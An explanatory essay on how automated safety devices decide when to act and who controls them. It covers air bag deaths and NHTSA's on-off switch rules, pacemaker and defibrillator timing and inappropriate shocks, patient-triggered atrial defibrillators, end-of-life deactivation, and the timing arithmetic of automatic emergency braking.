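NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997) reports that air bags had saved about 2,620 people in the United States and killed 87 by November 1, 1997, or about one death for every 30 lives saved. Most of the 87 were not wearing a seat belt or were wearing it incorrectly. Almost all of them died in cars travelling at less than 20 mph (32 km/h), and NHTSA believed none would have died in a seat without an air bag.

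By January 2009, air bags had saved an estimated 28,244 people and were confirmed to have killed 296, including 191 children, according to NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009). The balance of lives saved and lost is very different for the driver and the front passenger.

| Air bag | Estimated lives saved | Confirmed deaths | Lives saved per death |
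|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's | 23,127 | 100 (92 adults, 8 children) | 231 |
| Front passenger's | 5,117 | 196 (13 adults, 183 children) | 26 |

Investigators confirmed each of these deaths, but the number of people saved is a statistical estimate, because nobody can identify who would have died without an air bag. NHTSA didn't break that estimate down by age, so it can't show whether early passenger air bags saved more children than they killed.

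The children killed included 29 infants in rear-facing child seats. Such a seat puts the baby's head close to the dashboard, and the bag drives the back of the seat into the baby's head. One five-month-old died in a crash that changed the car's speed by only 7 mph (11 km/h). Another 138 children killed by passenger air bags had no belt on or were wearing one incorrectly, and in 115 of those cases the driver had braked before the impact. Braking moves an unbelted child towards the dashboard, which could put the child in the path of the bag. Short adults were also at risk, because they often sit close to the steering wheel to reach the pedals. Of the 92 adult drivers killed, 33 were women no taller than 62 inches (157 cm).

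Early air bag sensors measured the crash but nothing about the person in the seat. In a moderate crash, firing both front bags might save an unbelted adult driver but kill an infant in the passenger seat. Firing the passenger bag would then be a false activation, and better predictions of crash severity could not have prevented it, because the right decision also depended on who was in the seat.

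American regulations also encouraged forceful air bags. When the car industry first developed air bags, fewer than one in eight Americans wore seat belts, and the industry saw the bag as an alternative to the belt. Phen and colleagues explain that manufacturers had optimised their systems for an average-sized man without a belt in a 48 km/h barrier crash. Australia and Canada, where most people wore belts, required air bags to protect only belted occupants, which makes the design much easier. The American approach did save many people who weren't wearing belts, who account for 16,882 of the 28,244 lives saved, or 60%. But it also harmed children and short adults, who had no say in the design and gained little from the extra force.

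Irwin reports that the most recent estimate from Bosch, which sells air bag control units, is 90,000 lives saved worldwide between 1980 and 2020. This figure is larger but harder to compare because it isn't set against a count of deaths.

Air bags can also kill because of a defective part, even when the decision to fire was right. In 2026 NHTSA announced an initial decision that certain inflators, probably imported illegally, were defective. Twelve of them had ruptured, killing ten people and severely injuring two. Better crash sensing would not have prevented this.

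### Letting owners switch off the bag

An owner can decide long before a crash whether the air bag should be able to fire, but US law prevented most owners from having it disabled. The law forbids manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair shops to disable safety equipment that regulations require. The ban doesn't cover owners, but few of them could safely disconnect an air bag themselves.

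In January 1997 NHTSA proposed an exemption that would have let any owner have an air bag deactivated without giving a reason. Owners would only have had to fill out a form stating that they had read a brochure about the safety consequences.

The final rule, issued that November, was much stricter. It replaced deactivation with an on-off switch, which had to be key-operated and have a light showing when the bag was off. Owners had to certify that they had read the brochure and that they or someone else who used the car belonged to a group at risk. NHTSA then had to approve the request before a dealer or repair shop could install the switch.

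The risk groups included drivers with certain medical conditions and drivers who could not keep their breastbone at least 10 inches from the air bag cover. Infants and children aged 1 to 12 also qualified if they had to ride in front, for example because the car had no back seat or they had a medical condition that the driver had to monitor.

NHTSA preferred a switch because it lets one person turn the air bag off without taking protection away from everyone else who uses the car. In January manufacturers had said they couldn't supply switches for existing cars soon enough, but several large ones later said they could. NHTSA argued that the vast majority of people were not at risk and would be less safe with the bag off. Most of those at risk could protect themselves better by wearing a belt, moving their seat back and putting children in the rear seat. Requiring owners to get approval for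 a switch would make them take the decision seriously and show the agency how many people were asking for switches, and why.

Although a switch has advantages over deactivation, NHTSA allowed only some people to have one because it judged that many other owners would turn off a bag that was more likely to save them than to kill them. The figures support this judgment for a belted adult who sits well back from the wheel. By 1997 air bags had saved 30 people for each one they killed, and most of those killed were unbelted or wearing their belts wrongly.

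There is still a reasonable case for free choice. An adult who usually drives alone bears most of the consequences and can read the same brochure as the officials who decide on the request. Such a driver might also consider death from a device that the government requires worse than death in a crash. An expected-value calculation treats the two deaths as equally bad, but it isn't obvious that the driver has to. The risk groups are also crude. A driver whose breastbone is 10½ inches from the cover doesn't qualify, although the danger doesn't suddenly disappear at 10 inches.

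This argument is much weaker for the passenger's air bag, because the person who turns it off is often not the person who needs it. A parent might turn it off for a child and forget to turn it back on for an adult. Letting drivers choose freely for their own bag would have been easier to defend, though someone else may drive the same car, and later owners may not notice the switch.

The rule depended heavily on owners' honesty. NHTSA expected them to certify their risk group truthfully and reserved the right to investigate, but it didn't plan to examine every driver's seating position, so an owner might have obtained a switch by lying.

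### Air bags that sense who is in the seat

NHTSA always regarded switches as a temporary measure. In May 2000 it issued a rule requiring advanced air bags, which respond to the occupant's size or position as well as the severity of the crash. The rule applied to a growing share of new cars from the 2004 model year and to all new passenger vehicles and light trucks from September 2010.

A proposal in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal, describes the air bag tests. In barrier crashes, cars must protect dummies representing an average man and a small woman, with and without seat belts. Manufacturers must also show, in a stationary car, that the passenger air bag won't harm dummies representing children aged one, three and six.

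Manufacturers can meet the child requirements with suppression, which keeps the bag from firing when sensors detect a small child or a child seat, or with low-risk deployment, in which the bag fires gently enough to stay within injury limits. About 95% of vehicles in the 2023 model year used suppression for at least one of the three child sizes, and the rest used low-risk deployment for all three.

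Suppression gives the car far more time for part of its decision. The car can detect a child in the seat during normal driving, so it has to assess only the severity of the crash in the first few milliseconds. The regulations also allow a system that tracks the occupant during the crash and suppresses the bag if the person gets too close to it, but no manufacturer has ever won approval for one.

Sensing the occupant can introduce new errors. If a system mistakes a small adult for a child, it may not deploy the bag in a crash where that adult needs it. Phen and colleagues found that the weight sensors available in 1998 had fundamental inaccuracies, and they warned that the sensors then available for detecting an occupant's position could sometimes be fooled.

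By 2024 NHTSA had confirmed no child deaths caused by air bags in vehicles certified to the advanced standard. But most of the decline in air bag deaths came before advanced air bags were common. These deaths, of adults and children together, fell from 52 in 1997 to 13 in 2003, the year before the 2004 models, and then to one in 2008.

One reason was that manufacturers had begun fitting less powerful air bags, which NHTSA temporarily allowed. Phen and colleagues expected these bags in 1998 models and predicted that they would be less dangerous to children and small adults but might protect large, unbelted people less in severe crashes. NHTSA's 2009 figures show the rate of child deaths from passenger air bags for each model year, adjusted for the number of cars and how long they had been on the road.

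| Model year | Children killed by passenger air bags | Deaths per million vehicle-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 62 | 0.539 |
| 1996 | 37 | 0.330 |
| 1997 | 33 | 0.234 |
| 1998 | 9 | 0.065 |
| 1999 | 5 | 0.035 |
| 2000 | 3 | 0.022 |

The rate fell by 72% between the 1997 and 1998 models. Parents were also moving children to the back seat during these years, encouraged by warning labels, publicity and new state laws. That should have reduced deaths in cars of every model year, so the drop from one model year to the next suggests that weaker bags helped too. But older cars had spent more time on the road before parents changed their habits, which exaggerates the difference. NHTSA credits much of the long-term decline to child safety campaigns, and describes advanced air bags as a backstop for children who still ride in front.

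The success of advanced air bags led NHTSA to propose narrower rules for switches in September 2024. Owners of cars with advanced air bags would no longer be able to get a switch for a child aged 1 to 12 who had to ride in front. They could still get one for an infant in a rear-facing seat, but only if the car used low-risk deployment for such infants. NHTSA wanted more evidence on that method because a rear-facing seat is always very close to the air bag. It argued that automatic suppression was safer than a switch because people can forget to set a switch correctly.

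NHTSA also proposed to keep switches available indefinitely, after years of treating them as temporary. An advanced air bag may not detect some risks, such as a driver's medical condition. In police cars and ambulances, a firing air bag can also throw equipment at the people inside. NHTSA had been approving switches for these vehicles case by case, and it proposed a formal procedure for them.

The proposal had not taken effect by August 2026, when the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, still limited switches to vehicles built before September 2015. But NHTSA has approved some requests for newer vehicles by choosing not to enforce that limit. Few people ask for a switch any more. In the 2024 proposal, NHTSA assumed 58 requests a year, the average for 2015 to 2017, while its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2025) used an older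 estimate of 150. NHTSA later reported that it had received no public comments on that notice, which was about renewing the request form.

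## Pacemakers and implanted defibrillators

Unlike most air bags, which never fire, a pacemaker checks at every heartbeat whether it needs to act, or about 100,000 times a day at 70 beats a minute. It sits under the skin of the chest and connects to the heart through one or more wires called leads. According to *Patients’ Perspective on Termination of Pacemaker Therapy*, doctors implanted the first pacemaker in 1958, and about 75,000 people a year now receive one in Germany alone.

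An implanted defibrillator looks much like a pacemaker, but its main job is to stop fast heart rhythms that can kill. It may go years without delivering a shock, and the shocks are painful.

### How a demand pacemaker works

Each normal heartbeat starts in the sinus node, a patch of tissue in the upper right of the heart. Its electrical signal spreads across the two upper chambers, the atria, and then travels down to the two lower chambers, the ventricles, which do most of the pumping. In some people the sinus node fires too slowly, and in others the signal doesn't reach the ventricles, a fault called heart block.

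A demand pacemaker supplies only the beats that the heart misses. The simplest kind has one lead, in a ventricle, and one timer. The doctor sets a lower rate, which is the slowest heart rate the device will allow. The timer runs for 60,000 milliseconds divided by that rate, or 1,000 ms at 60 beats a minute. When the pacemaker senses a natural beat, it only restarts the timer. If the timer runs out, the pacemaker sends a small pulse that makes the ventricle contract, and restarts the timer. Doctors call this mode VVI, using a code that *Post operative temporary epicardial pacing* sets out. The first V means that the device paces the ventricle, the second V that it senses the ventricle, and the I, for inhibited, that it holds back its pulse when it senses a beat.

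Suppose a heart beats every 860 ms, or about 70 times a minute, and then leaves out one beat.

| Time | What happens | Timer will run out at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Natural beat; timer restarts | 1,000 ms |
| 860 ms | Natural beat; timer restarts | 1,860 ms |
| 1,720 ms | Expected beat doesn't come | 1,860 ms |
| 1,860 ms | Timer runs out; pacemaker sends a pulse and restarts the timer | 2,860 ms |
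| 2,580 ms | Natural beat; timer restarts | 3,580 ms |

The pacemaker shortens the longest gap between beats from 1,720 ms to 1,000 ms. One missing beat does no harm, but in severe heart block the ventricles may stop long enough to make a person faint or die.

Pacemakers with leads in both an atrium and a ventricle run several timers, which can interact in unexpected ways. *Rapid atrial pacing above the maximum sensor rate* gives the example of a pacemaker that a doctor has set to a lower rate of 60 beats a minute, with a 250 ms delay between pacing the atrium and pacing the ventricle. In some modes, the device waits 750 ms after a ventricular beat before pacing the atrium again, so a full cycle takes 1,000 ms. If the heart's own signal reaches the ventricle in only 120 ms, the cycle shortens to 870 ms and the device paces at 69 beats a minute instead of 60.

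A pacemaker also has to avoid counting one beat twice. After each contraction, the ventricle produces another electrical signal as it recovers. If the device counted that signal as a new beat 300 ms after the real one, it would restart its 1,000 ms timer and not pace until 1,300 ms after the real beat, letting the heart slow to 46 beats a minute. To prevent this, the pacemaker has a refractory period, a set time after each beat during which signals don't restart the timer.

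The refractory period can itself cause errors. *Inappropriate Ventricular Pacing With Exercise in an 11‐Year‐Old Girl* describes a patient whose pacemaker had a refractory period of 330 ms, the factory setting. During exercise her heart reached 183 beats a minute, or one every 328 ms, and the device began to ignore one beat after another. When its 1,500 ms timer ran out, it paced her heart even though it was already beating fast. Her doctors shortened the refractory period to 270 ms, and the false activations stopped.

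A fixed lower rate suits someone at rest but may be too slow for climbing stairs. Many pacemakers therefore offer rate response, which uses a sensor, often one that detects body movement, to estimate how active the person is and shortens the timer to match. At 100 beats a minute, the timer runs for 600 ms. The doctor sets a maximum rate, which limits the harm if a bumpy car ride triggers the sensor. In *Incidence and Predictors of Pacing‐Induced Cardiomyopathy in Paced Patients*, a study of 173 patients, doctors had switched on rate response in 45%, and the average lower rate was 62 beats a minute.

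Pacing is automated partly because it is urgent and partly because it may have to continue day and night. In the study of 173 patients, half had their ventricles paced for about 99% of beats or more. A nurse with a heart monitor could probably react fast enough to pace a patient by hand for a few minutes, but nobody could do it all day, let alone while asleep. Someone who missed only one beat in a thousand would miss 100 a day, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display suggests that a real person would miss far more.

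A false activation also does little harm, since patients rarely feel a single pulse, so a pacemaker can act as soon as a beat is late. But constant pacing of the right ventricle weakens some patients' hearts over time, so doctors try to choose settings that let the heart do as much as it can by itself.

### Telling a dangerous rhythm from a harmless one

In ventricular fibrillation, the ventricles quiver and pump no blood. The person loses consciousness within seconds and dies within minutes unless a shock restores a normal rhythm. In ventricular tachycardia, the ventricles beat fast but in a more orderly way. This may be deadly, or it may stop by itself after a few seconds. A heart can also race without such danger, for example when someone runs upstairs or when the atria fibrillate and send rapid, irregular signals to the ventricles.

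*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* explains that a defibrillator treats a rhythm only if the heart rate stays above a programmed threshold for a programmed time. At rates where dangerous and harmless rhythms overlap, most devices can run further tests. One test checks how suddenly the fast rhythm began, because exercise speeds up the heart gradually, whereas ventricular tachycardia usually starts abruptly. Another checks whether the beat is regular, because atrial fibrillation makes the ventricles beat irregularly. A third compares the atrial and ventricular rates. If the ventricles are beating faster than the atria, as they do in more than 80% of ventricular tachycardias, the atria can't be driving them. The device can also compare the shape of the electrical signal with a stored example of the patient's normal beat.

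Any of these tests can misclassify a dangerous rhythm as harmless. Some defibrillators therefore have a time limit, after which they treat any rhythm that is still fast. But harmless fast rhythms are much more common than dangerous ones, so the limit mostly adds needless treatment. In one study, a three-minute limit led to needless treatment in 10% of harmless episodes. Specialists now advise switching the feature off or setting a longer limit.

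When the device identifies a dangerous rhythm, it may try antitachycardia pacing, a burst of pulses slightly faster than the rhythm. This often stops ventricular tachycardia without pain. Otherwise the device charges a capacitor, which takes several seconds, and delivers a shock.

Doctors call treatment inappropriate if the patient didn't have a dangerous ventricular rhythm. Besides atrial fibrillation, the cause may be a damaged lead or the same double counting that a pacemaker's refractory period is meant to prevent. In early studies, harmless fast rhythms alone led to inappropriate shocks in 37% to 50% of patients a year. In modern trials, the figure for all causes is between 1% and 5%, partly because the tests are better and partly because doctors now program defibrillators to wait before treating.

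### Waiting longer before treatment

For years doctors wanted defibrillators to act as fast as possible. The first patients had all survived at least one cardiac arrest, and ventricular fibrillation becomes harder to stop the longer it lasts. Early devices also kept no recordings of the heart's signals, so doctors had little idea how often the devices acted unnecessarily.

Moss and colleagues (2012) tested slower programming in the MADIT-RIT trial. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three groups. The patients were at high risk of a dangerous rhythm but had not yet had one. The table shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before the device treated it, and each group's risks compared with conventional programming.

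| Group | 170–199 beats a minute | 200–249 | 250 or more | Risk of inappropriate treatment | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 s | 1 s | 1 s | – | – |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 s | 2.5 s | 79% lower | 55% lower |
| Delayed | 60 s | 12 s | 2.5 s | 76% lower | 44% lower |

Over an average of 1.4 years, 20% of the conventional group and 4% of the high-rate group received inappropriate treatment. About 34 people (6.6%) died in the conventional group and about 16 (3.2%) in the high-rate group. The delayed group's lower death rate was not quite statistically significant.

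The share of patients who received appropriate treatment also fell, from 22% with conventional programming to 9% with high-rate programming. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* gives the usual definition, that a shock is appropriate if it responds to a fast ventricular rhythm that meets the programmed criteria. An appropriate treatment can still be a false activation, because the patient may not have needed it. If the treatments that the high-rate group went without had been saving lives, we would expect more deaths in that group, but there were fewer. Many of these rhythms must have stopped by themselves or done little harm.

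By waiting, a device can find out whether a fast rhythm will stop by itself. Suppose that 60 of every 100 fast rhythms stop within ten seconds. A device that waits ten seconds treats 40 rhythms instead of 100, but those 40 continue for ten more seconds before treatment. Most people can tolerate this at 170 beats a minute, but at 250 they may be about to collapse, so even the delayed group's devices waited only 2.5 seconds at that rate. A similar delay would not help an air bag, because a crash never stops by itself.

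The reason for the fall in deaths is less clear, as Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues acknowledged when they set out to study it in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*. Painful shocks are an obvious possible cause, and in an earlier trial patients who had an inappropriate shock were twice as likely to die. But this may be because sicker patients get more shocks. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* describes research in which repeated shocks set off by atrial fibrillation were associated with a worse outlook, while shocks caused by a faulty lead were not. This suggests that the atrial fibrillation itself caused much of the harm.

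Random assignment makes that explanation unlikely for MADIT-RIT, since the groups should have been about equally ill. But most of the inappropriate treatment in the trial was antitachycardia pacing. Only 4% of the conventional group and 2% of the high-rate group had a shock as their inappropriate treatment, so avoiding those shocks probably can't explain the whole difference in deaths. Needless pacing may do more harm than doctors had assumed. Chance may also have exaggerated the benefit, since there were only about 50 deaths in the two groups.

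Other trials support the change, though they don't always show fewer deaths. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* reports that in the earlier PREPARE study, which wasn't randomised, 9% of patients with longer detection and other less aggressive settings were shocked in the first year, compared with 17% of a previous group of patients, with no increase in fainting caused by fast rhythms. In ADVANCE III, a randomised trial, devices that waited for 30 fast beats out of 40 gave fewer inappropriate shocks than those that waited for 18 out of 24, without more fainting, but the death rates didn't differ significantly. About a quarter of the patients in ADVANCE III had already had a dangerous rhythm. There is still less evidence for such patients than for those in MADIT-RIT.

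Stuart notes in *AHA*, a news report on MADIT-RIT, that the defibrillator manufacturer Boston Scientific funded the trial. Stuart also quotes the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". Wilkoff accepted that defibrillators would then systematically miss some important rhythms, but expected more patients to survive overall.

### Guidance and factory settings

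In 2015 four professional societies for heart rhythm specialists recommended that a rhythm last at least 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 beats, before a defibrillator classifies it as needing treatment. Thirty beats take 9 seconds at 200 beats a minute and 6 seconds at 300. For patients who have never had a dangerous rhythm, the slowest rate that the device treats should be between 185 and 200 beats a minute. For patients who have had one, it should be at least 10 beats a minute below the rate of their known rhythm, but no higher than 200.

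Trials had tested certain settings on certain manufacturers' devices, and the societies worked out approximate equivalents for other brands. Some patients whose doctors used these equivalents were harmed. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, revised the equivalents to make such cases less likely. They also warned against giving individual cases too much weight. Doctors record in detail when a defibrillator fails to treat a deadly rhythm, but a patient who avoids an unnecessary shock never knows it, so the benefits of having the device wait before treating show up only in trials and large registries.

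Few doctors adopted the full recommendations. Perrotta, Calò and colleagues, in *Adherence to consensus-based implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming and impact on therapy delivery*, examined the device settings of 4,021 patients at 27 Italian centres. Before 2020 only 0.3% of devices met all the criteria for high-rate programming. In June 2020 Boston Scientific changed its factory settings to encourage such programming, and by 2023 the share had reached 15%. Doctors rarely changed the settings later, and the number of devices that met the criteria rose only from 179 at the first check to 183 at the last. Only 14 patients had the full delayed programming.

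Patients with high-rate programming were about half as likely to receive pacing or shocks for a fast rhythm. Perrotta and colleagues, two of whom work for Boston Scientific, had no data on deaths or fainting and couldn't tell which treatments were appropriate. Some doctors may also have had good reasons to keep a lower threshold, such as a patient's known slow tachycardia. Even so, a manufacturer's factory setting seems to have changed practice more in three years than expert advice had in the previous five.

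### Shocks that patients could trigger

Atrial fibrillation causes palpitations, breathlessness and tiredness, and over time it raises the risk of stroke. But it rarely kills within minutes, because the ventricles keep pumping. A shock can end it, but this can usually wait for hours, so the patient can choose when to have it.

InControl, a company in Redmond, Washington, built the Metrix, an implanted defibrillator for atrial fibrillation. *InControl's Metrix Atrioverter* (2011) dates the first human implant to November 1995. In automatic mode, the device was almost completely off more than 95% of the time, turning on at set intervals, such as every 20 minutes, to check the rhythm. A defibrillator for ventricular fibrillation could not stay off that long between checks. In another mode, the patient or a doctor held a magnet over the device, which then checked for atrial fibrillation and delivered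 a shock if it found any.

Control was divided by time frame, since the patient chose the hour of the shock but the Metrix still timed it to the millisecond. Precise timing mattered because an atrial shock that arrives while the ventricles are recovering from a beat can set off ventricular fibrillation. The device therefore synchronised its shock with a heartbeat and chose one that came more than 500 ms after the previous beat.

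Relias Media's *The Atrioverter* summarises the first long-term study of this implanted defibrillator, with 51 patients. During an average of nearly nine months, 41 of them had 227 episodes of atrial fibrillation. The device ended 96% of these episodes, or 86% if those in which the fibrillation soon returned count as failures. For safety, patients had to come to a clinic for their shocks, but those who had had one successful shock under observation could later trigger their own. In a comment on the study, the cardiologist John DiMarco wrote that most patients preferred to do this at a convenient time. They also reported feeling more in control of their condition.

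A later Medtronic device came with a handheld activator the size of a keychain. Benton (2002), in *Atrial Defibrillation*, explains that one button checked the rhythm and, if the device confirmed an arrhythmia, another started the shock. Patients at Benton's clinic could give themselves their first shock in a recliner with a nurse beside them, and they planned where they would sit and whom they wanted with them next time. Patients who didn't want to press the button could have an automatic shock at a chosen time of day, and others could keep both options.

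Sulke, Ujhelyi and colleagues (2004), in *Improving the Acceptability of the Atrial Defibrillator*, compared three ways of delivering the shock: triggered by the patient after taking a sedative, automatic at night with a sedative, and automatic at night without one. Each of the 15 patients tried all three in random order. Sedation cut reported pain by about 80%, whether the patient or the device triggered the shock. Twelve patients preferred to trigger it themselves, and three preferred the automatic shock with sedation. Since both methods included the sedative, pain relief alone can't explain the preference. But the study was small, and its participants had already agreed to live with an atrial defibrillator.

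Many patients eventually stopped using the Metrix, an implanted atrial defibrillator. *Treatment of atrial fibrillation with an implantable atrial defibrillator* (2003) followed patients for a median of 40 months. Of the 106 whose outcome was known, 39 still used its shocks, 14 used it only to monitor their rhythm, and 53 had had it switched off or removed. Of those 53, 15 stopped because they couldn't tolerate repeated shocks, 19 because the battery had run out, 12 because they had a slow heartbeat that needed a different pacemaker, and 7 because their hearts had come to need a stronger shock.

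The shocks still hurt when patients chose the moment. El Khoury and Bhakta, in *Is An Atrial Defibrillator Still An Option In Treating Patients*, report that about 27% of episodes needed more than one shock, and patients tended to find the second more painful whatever its strength. In one study, more than 80% of patients said they would accept a shock a month, but only about 45% would accept one a week. Quality of life improved after implantation even in patients who received no shocks, which El Khoury and Bhakta attribute partly to a placebo effect. A feeling of control may also have contributed, since these patients knew they could end an episode.

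Guidant bought InControl in 1998 and promptly shut it down. *InControl's Metrix Atrioverter* attributes the device's failure mainly to the pain of unsedated shocks. *Non-pharmacological Treatment of Atrial Fibrillation* says the new owners preferred a combined device that could also treat dangerous ventricular rhythms. Both explanations are plausible, and doctors soon had an alternative in ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue to prevent the faulty signals. Some newer pacemakers and defibrillators treat atrial fibrillation with automatic bursts of pacing. *Characteristics of successful termination of atrial fibrillation by atrial antitachycardia pacing* (Aizawa, Komura and colleagues, 2024) studied this treatment in 91 patients. Patients usually don't notice such pacing, so they have much less reason to want to choose when it happens.

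### Remote monitoring and machine learning

With most implanted heart devices, patients can't trigger or veto treatment. Doctors control the device by programming it when they implant it and at later check-ups. Between visits, many devices send recordings and warnings to the clinic from the patient's home. Remote monitoring can reveal a failing lead before it causes a shock, but only if somebody reads the warning in time.

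*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a 2025 review, notes that many of these alerts are false or unimportant and add to clinicians' work. Several teams are using machine learning to sort them. Van Krimpen, John and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Center Trained Residual Neural Network for Robust Classification*, trained a neural network on data from several hospitals to classify episodes of fast atrial rhythm recorded by pacemakers and defibrillators. *Application of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Arrhythmia Detection*, a 2026 review, reports that another network classified rhythms recorded by pacemakers with 95.2% accuracy and greatly reduced false alerts. Accuracy alone is a poor measure when real events are rare, because if only 5 alerts in 100 were genuine, a program that dismissed all of them would be 95% accurate.

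Machine learning may also help doctors decide who should get a defibrillator. In *Prediction of appropriate implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy using machine learning*, Chiba, Wegner and colleagues (2026) used routine clinical data to predict who would receive appropriate treatment from one. But in MADIT-RIT, much of the treatment classed as appropriate turned out to be unnecessary, so a model could predict perfectly when a defibrillator will act without identifying who would have died without it.

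Doctors usually have hours or days to check the results of such programs, whereas a defibrillator has seconds to act. Letting the device learn its own settings would be a bigger step. According to the 2025 review, researchers are exploring this with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour in response to feedback. One obstacle is the imbalance that Stiles and colleagues describe: a device gets no clear signal when it spares someone a needless shock, and deadly rhythms are too rare in any one patient to learn from safely.

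### Switching a device off

A magnet placed over an implanted device can change what the device does without reprogramming it. It stops most defibrillators from delivering shocks for as long as it stays in place, while pacing continues. It makes most pacemakers pace at a fixed rate regardless of the heart's own beats. Surgical teams use magnets because a device can register interference from electrical instruments as heartbeats. A magnet can also stop repeated shocks in a dying patient when nobody is available to reprogram the defibrillator.

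Permanent deactivation requires a decision in advance. A defibrillator doesn't detect that its owner is dying of cancer or heart failure, and it may shock a patient repeatedly in the last hours of life. *Operational Ethics in the Cardiovascular Intensive Care Unit* calls this the paradox of the "automatic lifesaver". In *Deactivation of implantable cardioverter defibrillator in Japanese patients with end‐stage heart failure*, Nakazawa, Suzuki and colleagues (2020) reviewed 51 patients with defibrillators who had died of worsening heart failure at a Tokyo hospital, only 12 of whom had had treatment deactivated. They point out that the course of heart failure is harder to predict than that of cancer, so doctors and patients may easily discuss deactivation too late. European guidance, described in *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit*, recommends that doctors raise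 the possibility of deactivation before implanting the device.

American heart rhythm specialists consider it ethical and legal to switch off either kind of device at a patient's request, even if the patient isn't terminally ill. *Cardiologists' perspective on termination of pacemaker therapy* reports less agreement in Europe about switching off pacemakers and says German law on the question remains unsettled.

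Some people see a moral difference between switching off a defibrillator and switching off a pacemaker because of how soon the patient may die. When a doctor switches off a defibrillator, the heart goes on beating as before, and the patient dies later of the underlying illness. A patient who depends on a pacemaker may die within minutes of losing it, which can feel to everyone present more like killing than letting die. *The Role of Palliative Care in the Cardiac Intensive Care Unit* makes this distinction, arguing that deactivating a defibrillator is not euthanasia because death doesn't follow at once and the doctor doesn't actively cause it.

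Speed is a weak basis for the distinction. Patients may also die within minutes when doctors withdraw a ventilator, which the medical profession broadly accepts if the patient wanted it. In both cases the patient dies of a condition that the machine was holding off. Another argument is that an implanted device, unlike a ventilator, has become part of the patient's body. *Proposal and Rationale for a Cardioethics Curriculum* calls this the "biofixtures" argument. It may explain why deactivation is emotionally harder, but it applies equally to defibrillators, so it can't justify treating pacemakers differently from them.

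The consequences of switching off a pacemaker also vary among patients. Someone with severe heart block may need the device to survive. For someone with a slow sinus node, it mainly prevents fainting, breathlessness and fatigue, and switching it off would probably not cause death. A rule that forbids deactivating pacemakers but allows deactivating defibrillators would therefore be based on the wrong distinction.

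A better reason to handle the two devices differently at the end of life is that they affect dying patients differently. A defibrillator can cause a dying person pain and briefly prolong dying, so a patient who wants only comfort has good reason to have it switched off. Patients usually can't feel pacing, and it rarely prolongs dying, because the failing heart eventually stops responding to the pulses. Switching off a pacemaker may also bring back breathlessness and fatigue. Doctors can therefore advise most dying patients to keep the pacemaker on, while still respecting a patient's decision to refuse it.

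## Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking waits for the driver to act, much as a defibrillator with modern settings waits to see whether a fast heart rhythm will stop by itself. When a car is heading for a stopped vehicle, the danger is often clear a second or two before impact. That is far more time than an air bag has, and sometimes enough for a person to brake or steer.

### From a warning to full braking

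Radar, cameras or both measure the distance to whatever is ahead and how quickly the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time to collision. If a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) is 40 metres from a stopped car, the time to collision is 2.9 seconds.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes a system that first warns the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver brakes too weakly, the system adds braking force, which is a form of shared control. If the driver doesn't brake at all, the system brakes by itself.

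Suppose a surprised driver takes 1.5 seconds to notice the stopped car, decide to brake and reach the pedal. At 50 km/h the car covers 20.8 metres in that time without slowing. On a dry road good brakes can slow a car by about 8 metres per second every second, so stopping takes another

13.9² / (2 × 8) ≈ 12.1 metres

The driver therefore needs 32.9 metres, and covers nearly two-thirds of it before the brakes begin to slow the car. A machine that responds almost at once can leave the decision to the driver until the cars are about 12 metres apart, or 0.87 seconds from impact. If it brakes any later, they will collide.

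| Full braking starts this long before impact would occur | Distance left | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 12.5 m | No impact |
| 0.8 s | 11.1 m | 14 km/h |
| 0.7 s | 9.7 m | 22 km/h |
| 0.6 s | 8.3 m | 28 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 6.9 m | 33 km/h |

The first tenth of a second of delay adds the most to the speed of impact, because a car loses most of its speed over the last few metres of braking. Brakes also take a moment to reach full force, so a real system has to start braking somewhat earlier.

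Adding force to a driver's braking can matter as much as braking without the driver. A driver who brakes at only half the possible deceleration needs 24 metres to stop instead of 12, not counting the distance covered while reacting.

The case for waiting also depends on speed. To stop in time, a car must start braking when the time left before impact is its speed divided by twice its deceleration, which is 0.87 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.4 seconds at 80 km/h. Moving a car two metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. So at 50 km/h the last chance to brake and the last chance to swerve come at about the same time, but at 80 km/h a machine designed to avoid any contact must brake half a second before a skilled driver would run out of time to steer around the obstacle.

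Time to collision can also fail to show danger. Two cars travelling 12 metres apart at 80 km/h aren't closing, but if the front car brakes at half the acceleration of gravity, the gap will be gone in 2.2 seconds. The system therefore also has to measure how hard the car in front is slowing.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes control the pressure at each wheel, whether the driver or the automatic system starts the braking. A wheel that locks slides over the road, which usually lengthens the stop and leaves the driver unable to steer. Sensors measure how fast each wheel turns. If a wheel slows much more abruptly than the car could, the system releases some of that wheel's brake pressure, lets the wheel speed up, and applies the pressure again. It can repeat this many times a second.

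Drivers of older cars learned to pump the brake pedal to keep the wheels from locking, but nobody can pump it as fast as an anti-lock system does or treat each wheel separately. The system releases and reapplies pressure automatically, and the driver can neither approve nor veto this. But it does so only while the driver is braking, and it stops when the driver lifts their foot. The system also preserves steering, which gives the driver more control over where the car goes.

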